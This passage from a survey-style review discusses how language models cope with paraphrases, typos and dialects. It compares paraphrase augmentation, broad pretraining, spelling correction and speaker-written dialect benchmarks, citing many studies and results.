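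The consistency term does not include the correct answer, y, so it would have pulled the two predictions together the same way if that answer had been "no". When Sadanandan and Behzadan trained on this term alone, the model learned to answer "yes" to every question, which made it perfectly consistent but no more accurate than chance.

The combined loss worked much better. After training on 500 pairs of questions, the share of test questions whose answer flipped under a paraphrase fell from 14.6 percent (23 of 158) to 4.4 percent (7 of 158). Accuracy fell from 84.2 to 82.3 percent, a difference of three questions. On X-rays from a Spanish collection not used in training, the flip rate fell from 13.6 to 7.8 percent. Sadanandan and Behzadan report no run with the plain loss alone, but they mention that in early trials, giving correctness more weight reduced the gains in consistency.

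### A large gain in a small medical model

In *RetiJev*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a family of small models that answer multiple-choice questions about eye disease. Some questions require the model to apply a published grading scale to a patient's note, for example to grade retinal damage from diabetes. In a pilot with three such scales, they trained two versions of a model with 0.8 billion parameters, one only on notes in a standard form and the other also on one paraphrase of each training case.

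Software produced the notes without involving patients or doctors. A program generated the findings of an imaginary patient, such as the number of haemorrhages in each quarter of the retina, and computed the correct grade by rule. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a commercial language model, then turned the findings into a note. For the paraphrases, it also had to follow two rewriting instructions that varied from case to case, such as spelling out numbers or describing the left eye first.

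Liu and colleagues tested both versions on new cases, using notes in the standard form, notes paraphrased by DeepSeek, and notes paraphrased by Qwen3.8-Flash, which had written none of the training notes. For comparison, they also tested two general models that had not been trained on the task. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Test notes | Trained on standard notes | Trained with paraphrases | Qwen3.8-27B | Jev 1.13 |
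|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.6 | 99.9 | 87.2 | 92.7 |
| Paraphrased by DeepSeek | 83.0 | 99.5 | 84.7 | 93.1 |
| Paraphrased by Qwen | 78.1 | 97.4 | 83.3 | 92.0 |

The paraphrases closed nearly the whole gap for the familiar generator and most of it for the unfamiliar one:

DeepSeek: (99.5 − 83.0) / (99.6 − 83.0) = 16.5 / 16.6 ≈ 99%

Qwen: (97.4 − 78.1) / (99.6 − 78.1) = 19.3 / 21.5 ≈ 90%

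Accuracy on unaltered text did not fall. The result on Qwen's paraphrases matters more, because it shows that the model had learned more than DeepSeek's typical phrasing.

Rewording lowered the two general models' scores by at most four points, compared with 17 to 22 for the small model trained on standard notes. Much of the small model's brittleness probably came from its training on one narrow style of note. If so, the paraphrases mainly prevented damage that fine-tuning would otherwise have done. That is useful to a developer who has to fine-tune, but it doesn't imply that a general model would gain 20 points from the same training. The pilot also had no model trained on two standard notes per case, so it can't fully separate the effect of new wording from the effect of more text.

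Its main limitation is that language models, rather than clinicians, wrote all the paraphrases. Liu and colleagues also discarded any note from which a model couldn't recover all the original findings exactly. This check protects the labels but removes the vague and incomplete notes that busy doctors write. On a harder test that included clinical shorthand and findings from earlier visits, the smallest of the final models scored 89.8 percent, compared with 95.9 percent on ordinary paraphrases by Qwen, although the harder test also had more borderline cases. Liu and colleagues call for an evaluation on real cases labeled by clinicians.

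The pilot tested the plain method, but for other questions, such as which investigation a patient needs next, Liu and colleagues added a consistency term that compares each prediction with a running average of the model's earlier predictions for the same case. With the term, accuracy rose from 79.7 to 80.3 percent on clinical decisions and from 65.9 to 68.9 percent on diagnosis. The diagnosis test had only 164 questions, so that gain amounts to five more correct answers. Accuracy on grading also rose by half a percentage point, though the term didn't apply to grading questions. The evidence that a consistency term adds much to training on altered text is therefore weak.

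### Smaller gains on general questions

Results on broader question answering are less impressive. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a general language model, on paraphrased factual questions from the SimpleQuestions collection. They then tested it on eight paraphrases of each test question, written in turn by four models and filtered to keep those that preserved the meaning. Accuracy on individual paraphrases rose by 2.9 to 5.2 points on SimpleQuestions and by 1.4 to 2.7 points on PopQA, a second collection.

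The share of questions for which the model got every paraphrase right rose more. On the training method's own paraphrases of SimpleQuestions, it rose from 6.1 to 16.9 percent, while the share with at least one right answer fell from 38.3 to 35.4 percent. Fine-tuning seems to have made the model's answers more uniform, so that it always missed some questions it had sometimes answered correctly before. Fine-tuning couldn't supply missing knowledge, and even afterwards the model got only about a quarter of the paraphrased SimpleQuestions items right. Yu and colleagues compare the fine-tuned model with the original rather than with one fine-tuned on unaltered questions, so some of the gain may come from practice with this type of question.

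In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) tried a more elaborate version on multiple-choice questions. Each training example contained a question and a paraphrase, and the model had to restate the question, paraphrase it and check that its answer stayed the same. On general-knowledge questions, the accuracy of three small models rose by 1.7 to 3.8 points. The standard deviation of Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy across three wordings of a question fell from about 22 points to 16.

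The improvement for Llama is hard to interpret because Choi built the test from questions that Llama had answered inconsistently. Almost any change to the model would make it look more consistent on such a set. The other two models, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 4B, improved much less on the same questions, and Mistral became slightly less consistent in mathematics.

### Edits that change the right answer

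Augmentation relies on the original label still being correct for the altered text. As with stress tests, this holds for some tasks and not others. If an alteration removes "tomorrow" from the reminder request, the label is still correct for a classifier that sorts requests by type, but not for a system that extracts the date. If random deletion removes "not" from a review, even the sentiment label is wrong.

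Replacing a word with a synonym can change the meaning of a sentence when the word has several senses. In an example from Wei and Zou, the "back roads of life" became the "backward road of life". Errors in paraphrases can be harder to notice. On the retinopathy scale in the RetiJev pilot, the difference between 20 and 21 haemorrhages in a quarter of the retina can decide the grade, so a paraphrase that rounds 21 to "about 20" may have the wrong label.

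False labels do far more harm than odd text. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* reports what happened to three language models when either the text or the labels of their training data contained errors. These are their accuracies on sentiment classification, in percent, with the level of noise in brackets:

| Model | Clean training data | Typos (40%) | Flipped labels (20%) | Flipped labels (40%) |
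|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.9 | 90.7 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 94.4 | 94.2 | 90.7 | 57.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 94.1 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 85.1 |

Llama 2 scored higher with 30 percent label noise (95.1 percent) than with none, so small differences in this study mean little. But the collapse at 40 percent noise is too large to dismiss. An augmentation method that often changes the right answer could do more damage than the typos or rewordings it was meant to guard against.

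One remedy is to edit less. Wei and Zou found that α = 0.1 worked well for all four operations, while replacing or deleting many words hurt accuracy. In *AEDA*, Karimi, Rossi and Prati (2021) only inserted punctuation marks at random. Classifiers trained this way outperformed those trained with EDA on all five datasets they tested. However, stray punctuation is a narrow kind of variation.

Developers can also filter the altered copies. Dal Bianco and colleagues discarded paraphrases that shared too few characters and words with the original. This takes little compute, but a sentence that has lost only the word "not" could still pass. Yu and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek-V3, to check whether each paraphrase meant the same as the original. It classified only 65 percent of the paraphrases from a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, as preserving the meaning, so using them unfiltered would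 risk many false labels.

RetiJev uses the strictest check, in which a model extracts the findings from each note and a program compares them with the originals. This catches a changed number that a general judgement of similarity might miss. The check works only when developers can list every fact the answer depends on. For the training notes, the same model wrote the text and extracted the findings, so the check could miss a misreading that the model makes consistently.

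Wei and Zou's check of their labels is less convincing. They passed original and altered sentences through a network trained without augmentation and found that its internal representations of the two were close together. A network that ignores "not" would also place a sentence and its negation close together, so the result doesn't establish that the alterations preserved meaning.

### Paraphrases that are all alike

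A language model may preserve a sentence's meaning by changing almost nothing. Asked for three versions of the reminder request, it might replace "call" with "phone", then with "ring", and then move "please" to the end. Training another model on these versions would do little to help it recognise "don't let me forget the doctor tomorrow".

Yu and colleagues measured this trade-off on a set of factual questions. Their diversity score rises as a question's paraphrases differ more from one another in wording and in meaning, which is measured automatically.

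| Paraphrasing model | Paraphrases that kept the meaning | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 98.7% | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.3% | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.4% | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 96.0% | 0.89 |
| Hallucination-R1 (3B) | 87.5% | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.7% | 0.90 |

The two Qwen3 models mostly wrote near-copies, and Qwen2.5-3B varied its wording at the expense of meaning. To address this, Yu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a version of Qwen2.5-3B called Hallucination-R1. A paraphrase received no reward if the judge marked its meaning as changed. Otherwise, its reward was larger the more it differed from the other paraphrases of the same question. In a second stage, the paraphrase had to make a question-answering model give a wrong answer.

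This training helped the small model a great deal, but DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B struck a better balance between diversity and keeping the meaning with only a prompt. DeepSeek-V3 was also the judge, so its score for keeping the meaning may be too high. A developer who can afford a larger paraphrasing model may not need to train for diversity.

Simpler measures also help. Dal Bianco and colleagues removed near-copies by setting an upper limit on similarity as well as a lower one. Liu and colleagues varied the instructions, so that one note spelled out its numbers and another began with the left eye. None of these measures ensures that the variety resembles the variation in real users' language.

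### Loss of clean accuracy

Training on altered text doesn't have to lower accuracy on clean text. The RetiJev pilot showed no loss, and typos in the training data barely affected sentiment classification. But in Choi's experiment, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on mathematics questions fell from 73.8 to 68.5 percent even as its answers became more consistent. The other two models improved. Choi regards Llama's result as a possible trade-off between consistency and correctness in small models.

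The sign-language experiments suggest that the effect of altered text also depends on the dataset. Dal Bianco and colleagues scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Paraphrased training targets raised the score from 9.56 to 10.33 on German weather reports. They lowered it from 94.38 to 92.22 on a Greek collection and made almost no difference on a varied Argentinian one, where the system scored only about 1.2.

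The Greek collection has 331 different sentences across more than 10,000 clips, so a system can score very well by memorising them. A system trained on paraphrases sometimes produced another wording, which BLEU counts as an error even if the meaning is right. Part of the drop in score therefore comes from the metric. When Dal Bianco and colleagues had a language model judge the meaning instead, the results were more favourable to augmentation.

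The remedies all give the original data more influence. Sadanandan and Behzadan's combined loss does this through its term for correct answers. Wei and Zou suggest limiting the number of altered copies. They recommend 16 per sentence for a training set of 500 examples, but only four for sets of 5,000 or more, where additional copies didn't help. Dal Bianco and colleagues trained first on originals and paraphrases together, then on the originals alone, to bring the system back to the expected style. The Greek system also went through that final stage but still lost two points.

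## The case that broad pretraining does most of the work

A developer who trains on altered text has to choose the alterations, check the labels and watch for losses on clean text. Some researchers think a broadly pretrained model needs little of this extra training, because its pretraining text already covers most of what users will write. *How Effective is Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation for Pretrained Transformers?* (Longpre, Wang and DuBois, 2020) proposes this as a hypothesis. If it is right, augmentation should help only when it adds patterns that matter for the task and were missing from the pretraining text.

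### Typing errors in translation

The clearest evidence comes from machine translation, where Belinkov and Bisk had found severe brittleness in 2017. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, tested whether newer systems still had the problem. They added typing errors to a standard set of sentences with reference translations, putting one error in each affected word and varying the share of affected words from 10 to 100 percent. The errors were swapping two neighbouring letters, dropping a letter, doubling a letter, and hitting an adjacent key on the language's keyboard layout.

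Peters and Martins compared four kinds of system. The OPUS models are small, with 74 to 235 million parameters, each trained from scratch on a single language pair. NLLB has 3.3 billion parameters and translates between 202 languages. Tower is a 7-billion-parameter language model derived from Llama 2 and tuned for translation. The fourth is OpenAI's GPT-3.5, whose size is unknown. They report that none of the open models used any technique designed to make it robust.

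COMET, a learned metric, scored the translations. It saw the clean source sentence, so a system got no credit for faithfully translating a typo. For each system and kind of error, Peters and Martins then fitted a straight line through zero:

change in COMET score ≈ COMET-slope × share of words with an error

The slope estimates how many points a system would lose if every word contained an error. A slope of −73.6 implies a loss of about seven points when one word in ten has an error, and a slope of −3.9 a loss of less than half a point. These are the results for English to German:

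| System | Clean score | Swapped letters | Dropped letter | Doubled letter | Adjacent key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 84.6 | −73.6 | −69.4 | −56.4 | −74.1 |
| NLLB | 87.8 | −22.5 | −22.1 | −3.7 | −26.2 |
| Tower | 88.2 | −19.4 | −18.4 | −3.2 | −28.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.5 | −3.9 | −6.6 | −1.1 | −8.2 |

The clean scores are within four points of each other, but the slopes for swapped letters differ by a factor of almost 19. OPUS lost the most for every kind of error in all eight translation directions.

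A low slope can make mistakes hard for users to notice. When Peters and Martins increased the share of swapped letters in French sentences, NLLB and GPT-3.5 kept producing fluent English even as the translations got worse, so a reader who doesn't know French would have little reason to suspect a mistake.

Peters and Martins tested more models and found that neither size nor training on many languages explains the difference, though OPUS lacks both advantages. M2M-1.2B and NLLB-1.3B are both multilingual and almost equally large, but swapped letters hurt M2M nearly as much as they hurt OPUS, while NLLB-1.3B held up about as well as the NLLB model with 3.3 billion parameters. They could not say what caused the difference.

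### Real social-media posts

People rarely misspell every second word, and in MTNT, a collection of Reddit posts with professional translations, only about 2 percent of the English words are misspelled. The systems still ranked in the same order. From English to French, OPUS scored 77.5, NLLB 79.2, Tower 80.7 and GPT-3.5 81.3. But when Peters and Martins fine-tuned OPUS on other posts from the collection, its score rose to 79.4, slightly above that of the original NLLB, which has 14 times as many parameters. A little training on the right kind of text therefore made up for NLLB's advantage in scale and breadth.

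The Reddit posts have no clean versions, so these scores mix the effect of informal spelling with that of unfamiliar topics. To separate the two, Peters and Martins used MultiLexNorm, a collection of social-media posts with hand-corrected versions. They translated both versions and used an automatic metric to estimate how much the original spelling lowered translation quality. From English to German, the estimated drop was 6.5 points for OPUS, 2.7 for NLLB, 1.7 for Tower and 1.2 for GPT-3.5. This is the more convincing result for natural variation, although the collection has no reference translations and the estimate comes from another model.

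### Correcting the spelling first

Developers can also leave the translation model unchanged and correct errors in its input. Peters and Martins tried two correctors on English text. One was JamSpell, a fast, simple program that looks at three words at a time. The other was mT5, a language model with 1.2 billion parameters that they had fine-tuned to correct spelling.

Correcting artificial errors helped the weakest system, OPUS, the most. When at least half of the words contained an error, correction with mT5 raised OPUS's English-to-French score by more than 40 points. The gains for NLLB and Tower were smaller, and GPT-3.5 did slightly worse with correction. Correcting clean text barely lowered scores, by at most 0.11 points with mT5 and less than half a point with JamSpell.

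On the Reddit posts, both correctors lowered every system's score by at least one point. Correcting the posts with mT5 before translating them with Tower improved the translation of 29 percent of the posts and worsened 35 percent. Both correctors were trained on other kinds of text, and the posts contained few real misspellings, so the risk of changing a correct word outweighed the benefit. Even always picking the best of three translations, one from the original post and one from each corrected version, would have given OPUS a score of 78.7, below the 79.4 it reached through fine-tuning.

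### More robust or only more accurate?

A better model tends to do better on every test, so a small drop on unfamiliar text may only reflect high accuracy in general. *Effective robustness* removes that part. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) introduced the measure for models that recognise images:

effective robustness = accuracy under shift − accuracy under shift predicted from clean accuracy

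The prediction comes from a line fitted to the scores of many ordinary models. A model above the line does better on the shifted data than other models with the same accuracy on clean data.

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, tested more than 100 models on SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers are passages from Wikipedia articles. They built new test sets in the same way from *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. On average the models lost 3.8 points on the newspaper articles, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. The researchers answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves and lost at most 3.0 points, so the new questions weren't simply harder.

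The models include BiDAF, an older network; ELMo, an early pretrained word representation; and XLNet-123, a system based on a large pretrained model.

| Model | SQuAD | Amazon reviews | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 56.2 | 21.0 |
| BiDAF with ELMo | 85.9 | 69.2 | 16.7 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 85.7 | 9.2 |

Judged by the drop in score, XLNet-123 is more than twice as robust as BiDAF. We can find its effective robustness by using the two BiDAF systems as the baseline and converting all scores to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because the relationship is closer to a straight line on that scale. BiDAF's scores become 1.22 and 0.25, and those of BiDAF with ELMo become 1.81 and 0.81. XLNet-123's SQuAD score becomes 2.92.

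slope of the line = (0.81 − 0.25) / (1.81 − 1.22) ≈ 0.95

predicted log-odds on Amazon = 0.25 + 0.95 × (2.92 − 1.22) ≈ 1.87, or an F1 of about 87

effective robustness ≈ 85.7 − 87 ≈ −1

XLNet-123 did about as well on Amazon reviews as its SQuAD score predicts, so by this measure it is more accurate than BiDAF but no more robust. Two models are too few for a reliable baseline, but across all the models in the full study, SQuAD scores were highly predictive of scores on the new test sets.

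In translation, by contrast, clean accuracy can't explain the difference in robustness between OPUS and NLLB. From French to English, their clean scores were almost the same, 89.21 and 89.25, but their slopes for swapped letters were −66.0 and −20.8. The two studies' results probably differ partly because the studies varied different things. Peters and Martins changed only the spelling, whereas an Amazon review also differs from a Wikipedia article in topic, structure and the knowledge that a reader needs.

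*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to over 350 models with up to 175 billion parameters and 15 shifted datasets. Among fine-tuned versions of BERT and GPT-2, size did not correlate strongly with effective robustness. The models clearly above the line were mostly those with little or no training on SQuAD, which answered from an instruction alone or from a few examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning GPT models on 1,024 examples instead of 16 raised clean scores but lowered effective robustness.

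This supports the case for broad pretraining because it suggests that pretrained models already have some robustness and lose part of it during fine-tuning. But developers needn't avoid fine-tuning, since the best fine-tuned model scored about the same as the best prompted one on the shifted datasets and more than ten points higher on SQuAD.

### What generic remedies added

Researchers began comparing pretrained models with older ones, and with the usual remedies, several years before Peters and Martins. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained 13 models on one kind of text and tested them on another. On a task that involved rating how similar two sentences were, an older network's performance fell by over 35 percent on the new kind of text, while RoBERTa did slightly better on it than on the original kind. A BERT model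 trained for inference on telephone transcripts got 81.4 percent right on such transcripts and 82.3 percent on letters.

Larger versions of BERT did not have smaller drops. RoBERTa did better than the large BERT, and Hendrycks and colleagues point to its larger and more varied pretraining data. The amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because some of the fragile older models used word vectors trained on about 840 billion tokens, while BERT was trained on roughly 3 billion. Research on images also suggests that variety matters more than quantity. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that enlarging a training set without changing its composition leaves effective robustness unchanged. However, Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) compared ten models in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* and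 found that the pretrained ones handled noisy data worse than older ones.

Longpre and colleagues tested their hypothesis on two augmentation methods, the random word edits of *EDA* and back-translation. They fine-tuned three pretrained models on six datasets, with and without augmentation, and took the results for the older networks from Wei and Zou. The table shows the average gain in accuracy in percentage points. For the pretrained models, it shows the gain from whichever method did better.

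| Model | 500 training examples | Full training set |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM (not pretrained) | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| CNN (not pretrained) | +2.1 | +0.5 |
| BERT | +1.13 | +0.61 |
| XLNet | +0.56 | −0.01 |
| RoBERTa | −0.14 | +0.03 |

BERT, which had the least pretraining of the three, gained the most from augmentation. Longpre and colleagues also looked at film reviews that an LSTM could classify only after augmentation but that RoBERTa got right without it. These reviews contained unusually many rare words, which fits the idea that augmentation and pretraining teach some of the same things. All the test data came from the same source as the training data, so the experiment shows that generic augmentation adds little held-out accuracy to a pretrained model, but not whether it would have helped with typos or dialect.

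*Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared plain fine-tuning with five robustness methods on five tasks, each with three shifted test sets. No method helped consistently. With EDA, the accuracy of a sentiment classifier trained on product reviews fell from 49.9 to 48.0 percent on tweets and rose from 75.2 to 75.8 percent on film reviews. On natural language inference, EDA lowered held-out accuracy from 89.4 to 65.6 percent, possibly because many of its edits changed the right answer. The best method was FreeLB, which trains on small, deliberately harmful changes to the word vectors. It improved results on more than half of the datasets, but usually only slightly. Awadalla and colleagues found no noticeable benefit from FreeLB in question answering.

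Switching to a large general model made a bigger difference. Given a few product reviews as examples in its prompt, GPT-3.5 classified 65.3 percent of the tweets correctly, 15 points more than the fine-tuned classifier. It was three points worse than that classifier on product reviews.

These results are for generic methods. A targeted method can do far better. In the RetiJev pilot, paraphrases of the same kind of note closed most of the gap. Pretraining also does not remove the need for capability tests. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, fine-tuned 19 models with up to 13 billion parameters to recognise duplicate questions on Quora. All of them scored above 89 percent on held-out data, but on seven of the 53 CheckList tests, no model scored above 60 percent. Larger models generally did better, but only up to a point,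 as Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters did not improve on an older model with 11 billion.

### What the training data contained

Critics of the pretraining view reply that outsiders don't know what data a laboratory used to train its models. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-3.5's training data, and Peters and Martins themselves say that this makes it hard to draw scientific conclusions from the model's results. Besides ordinary web text, OpenAI may have deliberately included misspelled or paraphrased copies. If it did, GPT-3.5, the most robust system in their study, would be an example of data augmentation on a very large scale.

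The same secrecy makes test results harder to interpret. Yuan and colleagues warn that large models may have seen some of the supposedly unfamiliar test sets during pretraining, in which case a high score partly reflects memory. Effective robustness is also hard to measure, because it requires a clean test set that represents the training data, and no single test set represents the web.

NLLB and Tower are better evidence than GPT-3.5, because Peters and Martins could establish that the developers of these two models had used no special robustness training. Both lost far less than OPUS. But M2M also had broad multilingual training and was still fragile, so breadth alone does not guarantee robustness. For a developer who only has to choose a model, the cause of robustness matters less than the result. The larger general models were usually the safer choice, though models from 2025 and 2026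 still make mistakes on varied text.

GPT-3.5's results suggest where targeted training might still be worthwhile. Its slope for swapped letters was −4.8 when it translated misspelled English into Korean and −20.9 when it translated misspelled Korean into English. OPUS lost less on Korean errors than on English ones, so Korean errors are not harder for every system. GPT-3.5 may have been trained on much less misspelled Korean than misspelled English, though only OpenAI could check. If that is the reason, Longpre and colleagues' hypothesis predicts similar weaknesses in dialects that people speak every day but seldom write online.

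## The case for collecting language from real speakers and users

Pretraining can't make a model robust to a dialect that hardly appears in its training text. Advocates of collection want speakers and users to supply the missing language for tests and training. They argue that researchers' edits reproduce variation that is easy to program, such as swapped letters, whereas real text differs from standard text mostly in vocabulary, grammar, style and meaning. More web text may not fill the gap. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2022) note in *Multi-VALUE* that the filters developers apply to pretraining text can exclude English dialects other than standard American and British.

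### What informal text contains

Nonstandard spelling is common in informal writing, but estimates depend on the platform and on what researchers count. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, cite two older counts. In the first, from 2013, about a quarter of the words on Twitter fell outside a standard vocabulary. So did 17 percent of the words in edited English, which shows that many such words, presumably names and technical terms, aren't errors. In the second, from 2014, about a quarter of the words in text messages departed from standard spelling. In the Reddit posts that Peters and Martins studied, only about 2 percent of the words were misspelled.

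The spellings are more varied than typing slips. Srivastava and Chiang give examples from MultiLexNorm, the collection of social-media posts with hand-corrected versions. Some writers spell words as they pronounce them ("dey" for "they"), some lengthen them for emphasis ("ammmazing"), and some use informal contractions such as "tryna" and "finna". A program can repeat a letter in any word, but it can't produce "finna", which marks the immediate future, unless someone has supplied the word and the rules for using it. Someone must also supply any new senses that ordinary words have taken on.

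### How much text a model needs

If vocabulary and meaning matter most, developers need to know how much text a model requires to learn them. Srivastava and Chiang estimated this with nine programs that each alter text in one consistent way. One swaps related consonants, so "boots" becomes "poodz". Another replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet. Others drop grammatical endings, or replace words with narrower terms ("boot" with "buskin") or with their opposites.

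They applied each program to Wikipedia sentences and trained BERT and mBERT, its multilingual version, to fill in a hidden word. The training sets had 264, 2,641 or 26,415 sentences, and the test set had 931. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Alteration | Model | No training | 264 sentences | 2,641 sentences | 26,415 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consonants swapped | BERT | 2.6 | 3.4 | 15.3 | 18.8 |
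| | mBERT | 2.6 | 10.4 | 12.1 | 13.2 |
| Every letter replaced | BERT | 2.3 | 5.6 | 8.7 | 9.5 |
| | mBERT | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 5.2 |
| Endings dropped | BERT | 1.5 | 32.3 | 28.9 | 37.6 |
| | mBERT | 2.6 | 23.1 | 30.5 | 30.0 |
| Narrower terms | BERT | 0.1 | 2.0 | 9.5 | 29.6 |
| | mBERT | 1.7 | 5.2 | 17.6 | 28.9 |
| Opposites | BERT | 0.2 | 2.6 | 19.1 | 29.6 |
| | mBERT | 1.1 | 7.1 | 19.7 | 33.6 |
| None | BERT | 58.8 | 52.4 | 48.6 | 47.7 |
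| | mBERT | 42.0 | 38.8 | 31.6 | 34.4 |

With swapped consonants, mBERT made most of its gain from the first 264 sentences. BERT needed 2,641 sentences to do the same, and increasing that to 26,415 added only 3.5 points. With narrower terms and opposites, the same increase raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points.

Srivastava and Chiang attribute the early plateau to the model's lack of direct information about the letters in its tokens. A new meaning requires the model to relearn how people use a word, which it can do, given many examples.

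Each result comes from a single training run, and some of the recovery is smaller than it looks. Training on more Wikipedia text lowered mBERT's accuracy on unaltered text from 42.0 to 34.4 percent. After the largest amount of training, its accuracy on opposites was 97.6 percent of that lower score but 80 percent of the original one.

The experiments suggest that augmenting training data with more and more typos is of little use, because the benefit levels off early. Models keep benefiting from much more data when they are learning new vocabulary, but a program can generate dialect words only if someone has already recorded them. Collecting enough real text is difficult, because the experiments imply that speakers would have to write tens of thousands of sentences. The true number is probably higher, since the programs applied the same change throughout the text, while any one slang word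 is rare. Because these changes were artificial, the experiments support the case for real text only indirectly.

### Converting standard English by rule

Dialects differ from the standard language in spelling, grammar, vocabulary and meaning, and speakers can't remove these differences by typing more carefully. The cheapest way to produce dialect text is to convert standard text automatically. Ziems and colleagues wrote 189 conversion rules covering 50 English dialects. They based the rules on eWAVE, an atlas in which 87 linguists recorded which grammatical features occur in which varieties of English, and how commonly.

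The software analyses the grammar of a sentence and applies the chosen dialect's rules one after another. It applies obligatory features wherever they fit, features that are neither pervasive nor rare 60 percent of the time, and rare features 30 percent of the time. One rule produces a passive found in colloquial Singapore English. When a sentence has a passive verb and names the agent, the software keeps the subject and follows it with "give", the agent and the base form of the verb, so "The dog was chased by the cat" becomes "The dog give the cat chase".

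Seventy-two speakers of ten dialects checked the output. Each first judged whether dialect sentences were grammatical, and Ziems and colleagues compared the answers with published descriptions of the dialect the person claimed to speak. The speakers then reviewed about 19,000 pairs of original and converted sentences and marked the edits that sounded wrong. Of the 92 rules with at least five rated sentences, 74 were right more than 95 percent of the time, and all were right at least 81 percent of the time.

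That leaves about half of the rules without a reported accuracy. The number of speakers also varied widely, with 29 for Chicano English but only one for urban African American English. Whole sentences were correct less often than individual edits because errors accumulate. If a sentence has eight edits and each is right 95 percent of the time, the chance that all are right is 0.95⁸, or about 66 percent. In a set of questions about short passages, 82.7 percent of the conversions into Chicano English were correct, compared with 66.1 percent of those into Indian English, which has more features to insert. Speakers then reworded or removed the faulty edits, and the corrected questions became a second test set.

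### Benchmarks written by speakers

Other researchers ask speakers to write the test material themselves. Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) built the ReDial benchmark this way in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*. They hired 13 speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with some 33 million speakers worldwide, to rewrite 1,216 problems in programming, mathematics, logic and planning without changing the correct answers. Other AAVE speakers checked that the rewritten problems sounded natural, and people who don't speak the dialect checked that no essential information was missing.

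On average, the models solved 59.7 percent of the problems in standard English and 52.9 percent in AAVE. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) repeated the test with newer models on a modified version of ReDial. Yang removed duplicates, reworded some instructions and made the planning problems harder, so scores from the two tests aren't directly comparable.

| Test and model | Prompt | Standard English | AAVE | Drop in points |
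|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: GPT-4o | Direct | 83.2 | 71.6 | 11.6 |
| 2024: GPT-4o | Step by step | 82.6 | 78.4 | 4.3 |
| 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Direct | 86.5 | 81.0 | 5.5 |
| 2024: o1 | Direct | 89.2 | 86.6 | 2.6 |
| 2026: GPT-5.5 | Direct | 63.3 | 59.6 | 3.7 |
| 2026: GPT-5.5 | Step by step | 91.1 | 88.0 | 3.1 |
| 2026: Qwen 27B | Step by step | 92.3 | 87.9 | 4.4 |
| 2026: Llama 70B | Step by step | 73.7 | 69.3 | 4.4 |
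| 2026: Gemma 27B | Step by step | 66.7 | 65.1 | 1.6 |

GPT-4o's large drop comes mostly from planning problems, where its accuracy fell from 78.3 to 31.2 percent. These problems make up a fifth of the benchmark but account for about four fifths of the overall loss, and most of that loss disappeared when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5.5's drop of about three points is more typical. Its share of wrong answers rose from 8.9 to 12.0 percent, so an AAVE speaker would get about a third more wrong answers.

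Yang also compared AAVE with artificial edits on smaller models. AAVE lowered accuracy by 3.09 points, while random edits to letters and machine translation into other languages lowered it by at most 1.23, even though one of the edits deleted 15 percent of all characters. The way AAVE words are broken into tokens doesn't seem to be the main cause. When Yang split both versions of the problems into single characters, the accuracy gap widened in five models and narrowed in four.

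For languages other than English, the broadest resource is DialectBench. Faisal, Ahia and colleagues (2024), in *DIALECTBENCH*, assembled it from existing datasets covering 281 varieties and ten tasks. They measured the gap between a standard variety and a related one as a share of the standard score:

dialect gap = (score on standard variety − score on other variety) / score on standard variety

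Researchers trained older multilingual models on English data and tested them on other language varieties. The average gap was 12.5 percent for classifying texts by topic and 22.3 percent for recognising names. Because the datasets differ in subject and quality, part of a gap may be unrelated to dialect. Speakers also did not write all of the material. The inference test, for example, was translated from English.

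*DialectLLM* (2026) tests whether models can identify dialects and write in them. Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 70 percent and Qwen3-8B about 33 percent. Contrary to the paper's argument, a model that can't tell Nigerian from Philippine English may still reliably understand requests in either, since a reader can understand a request without knowing where its writer comes from.

### Why the two kinds of test disagree

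Rule-based tests appear to understate how much dialect lowers a model's accuracy. Lin and colleagues used grammatical rules to insert AAVE features into the standard version of ReDial. Accuracy generally fell further as they added more features, but even the most heavily altered text lowered it less than the versions written by AAVE speakers.

Ziems and colleagues found a slight difference in the other direction. Their RoBERTa question-answering model scored 81.8 on standard English, 76.1 on Indian English generated by their rules, and 77.7 on the questions that speakers had corrected. They conclude that their rules insert more dialect features than some speakers would use, and that the synthetic score is a lower bound on real performance.

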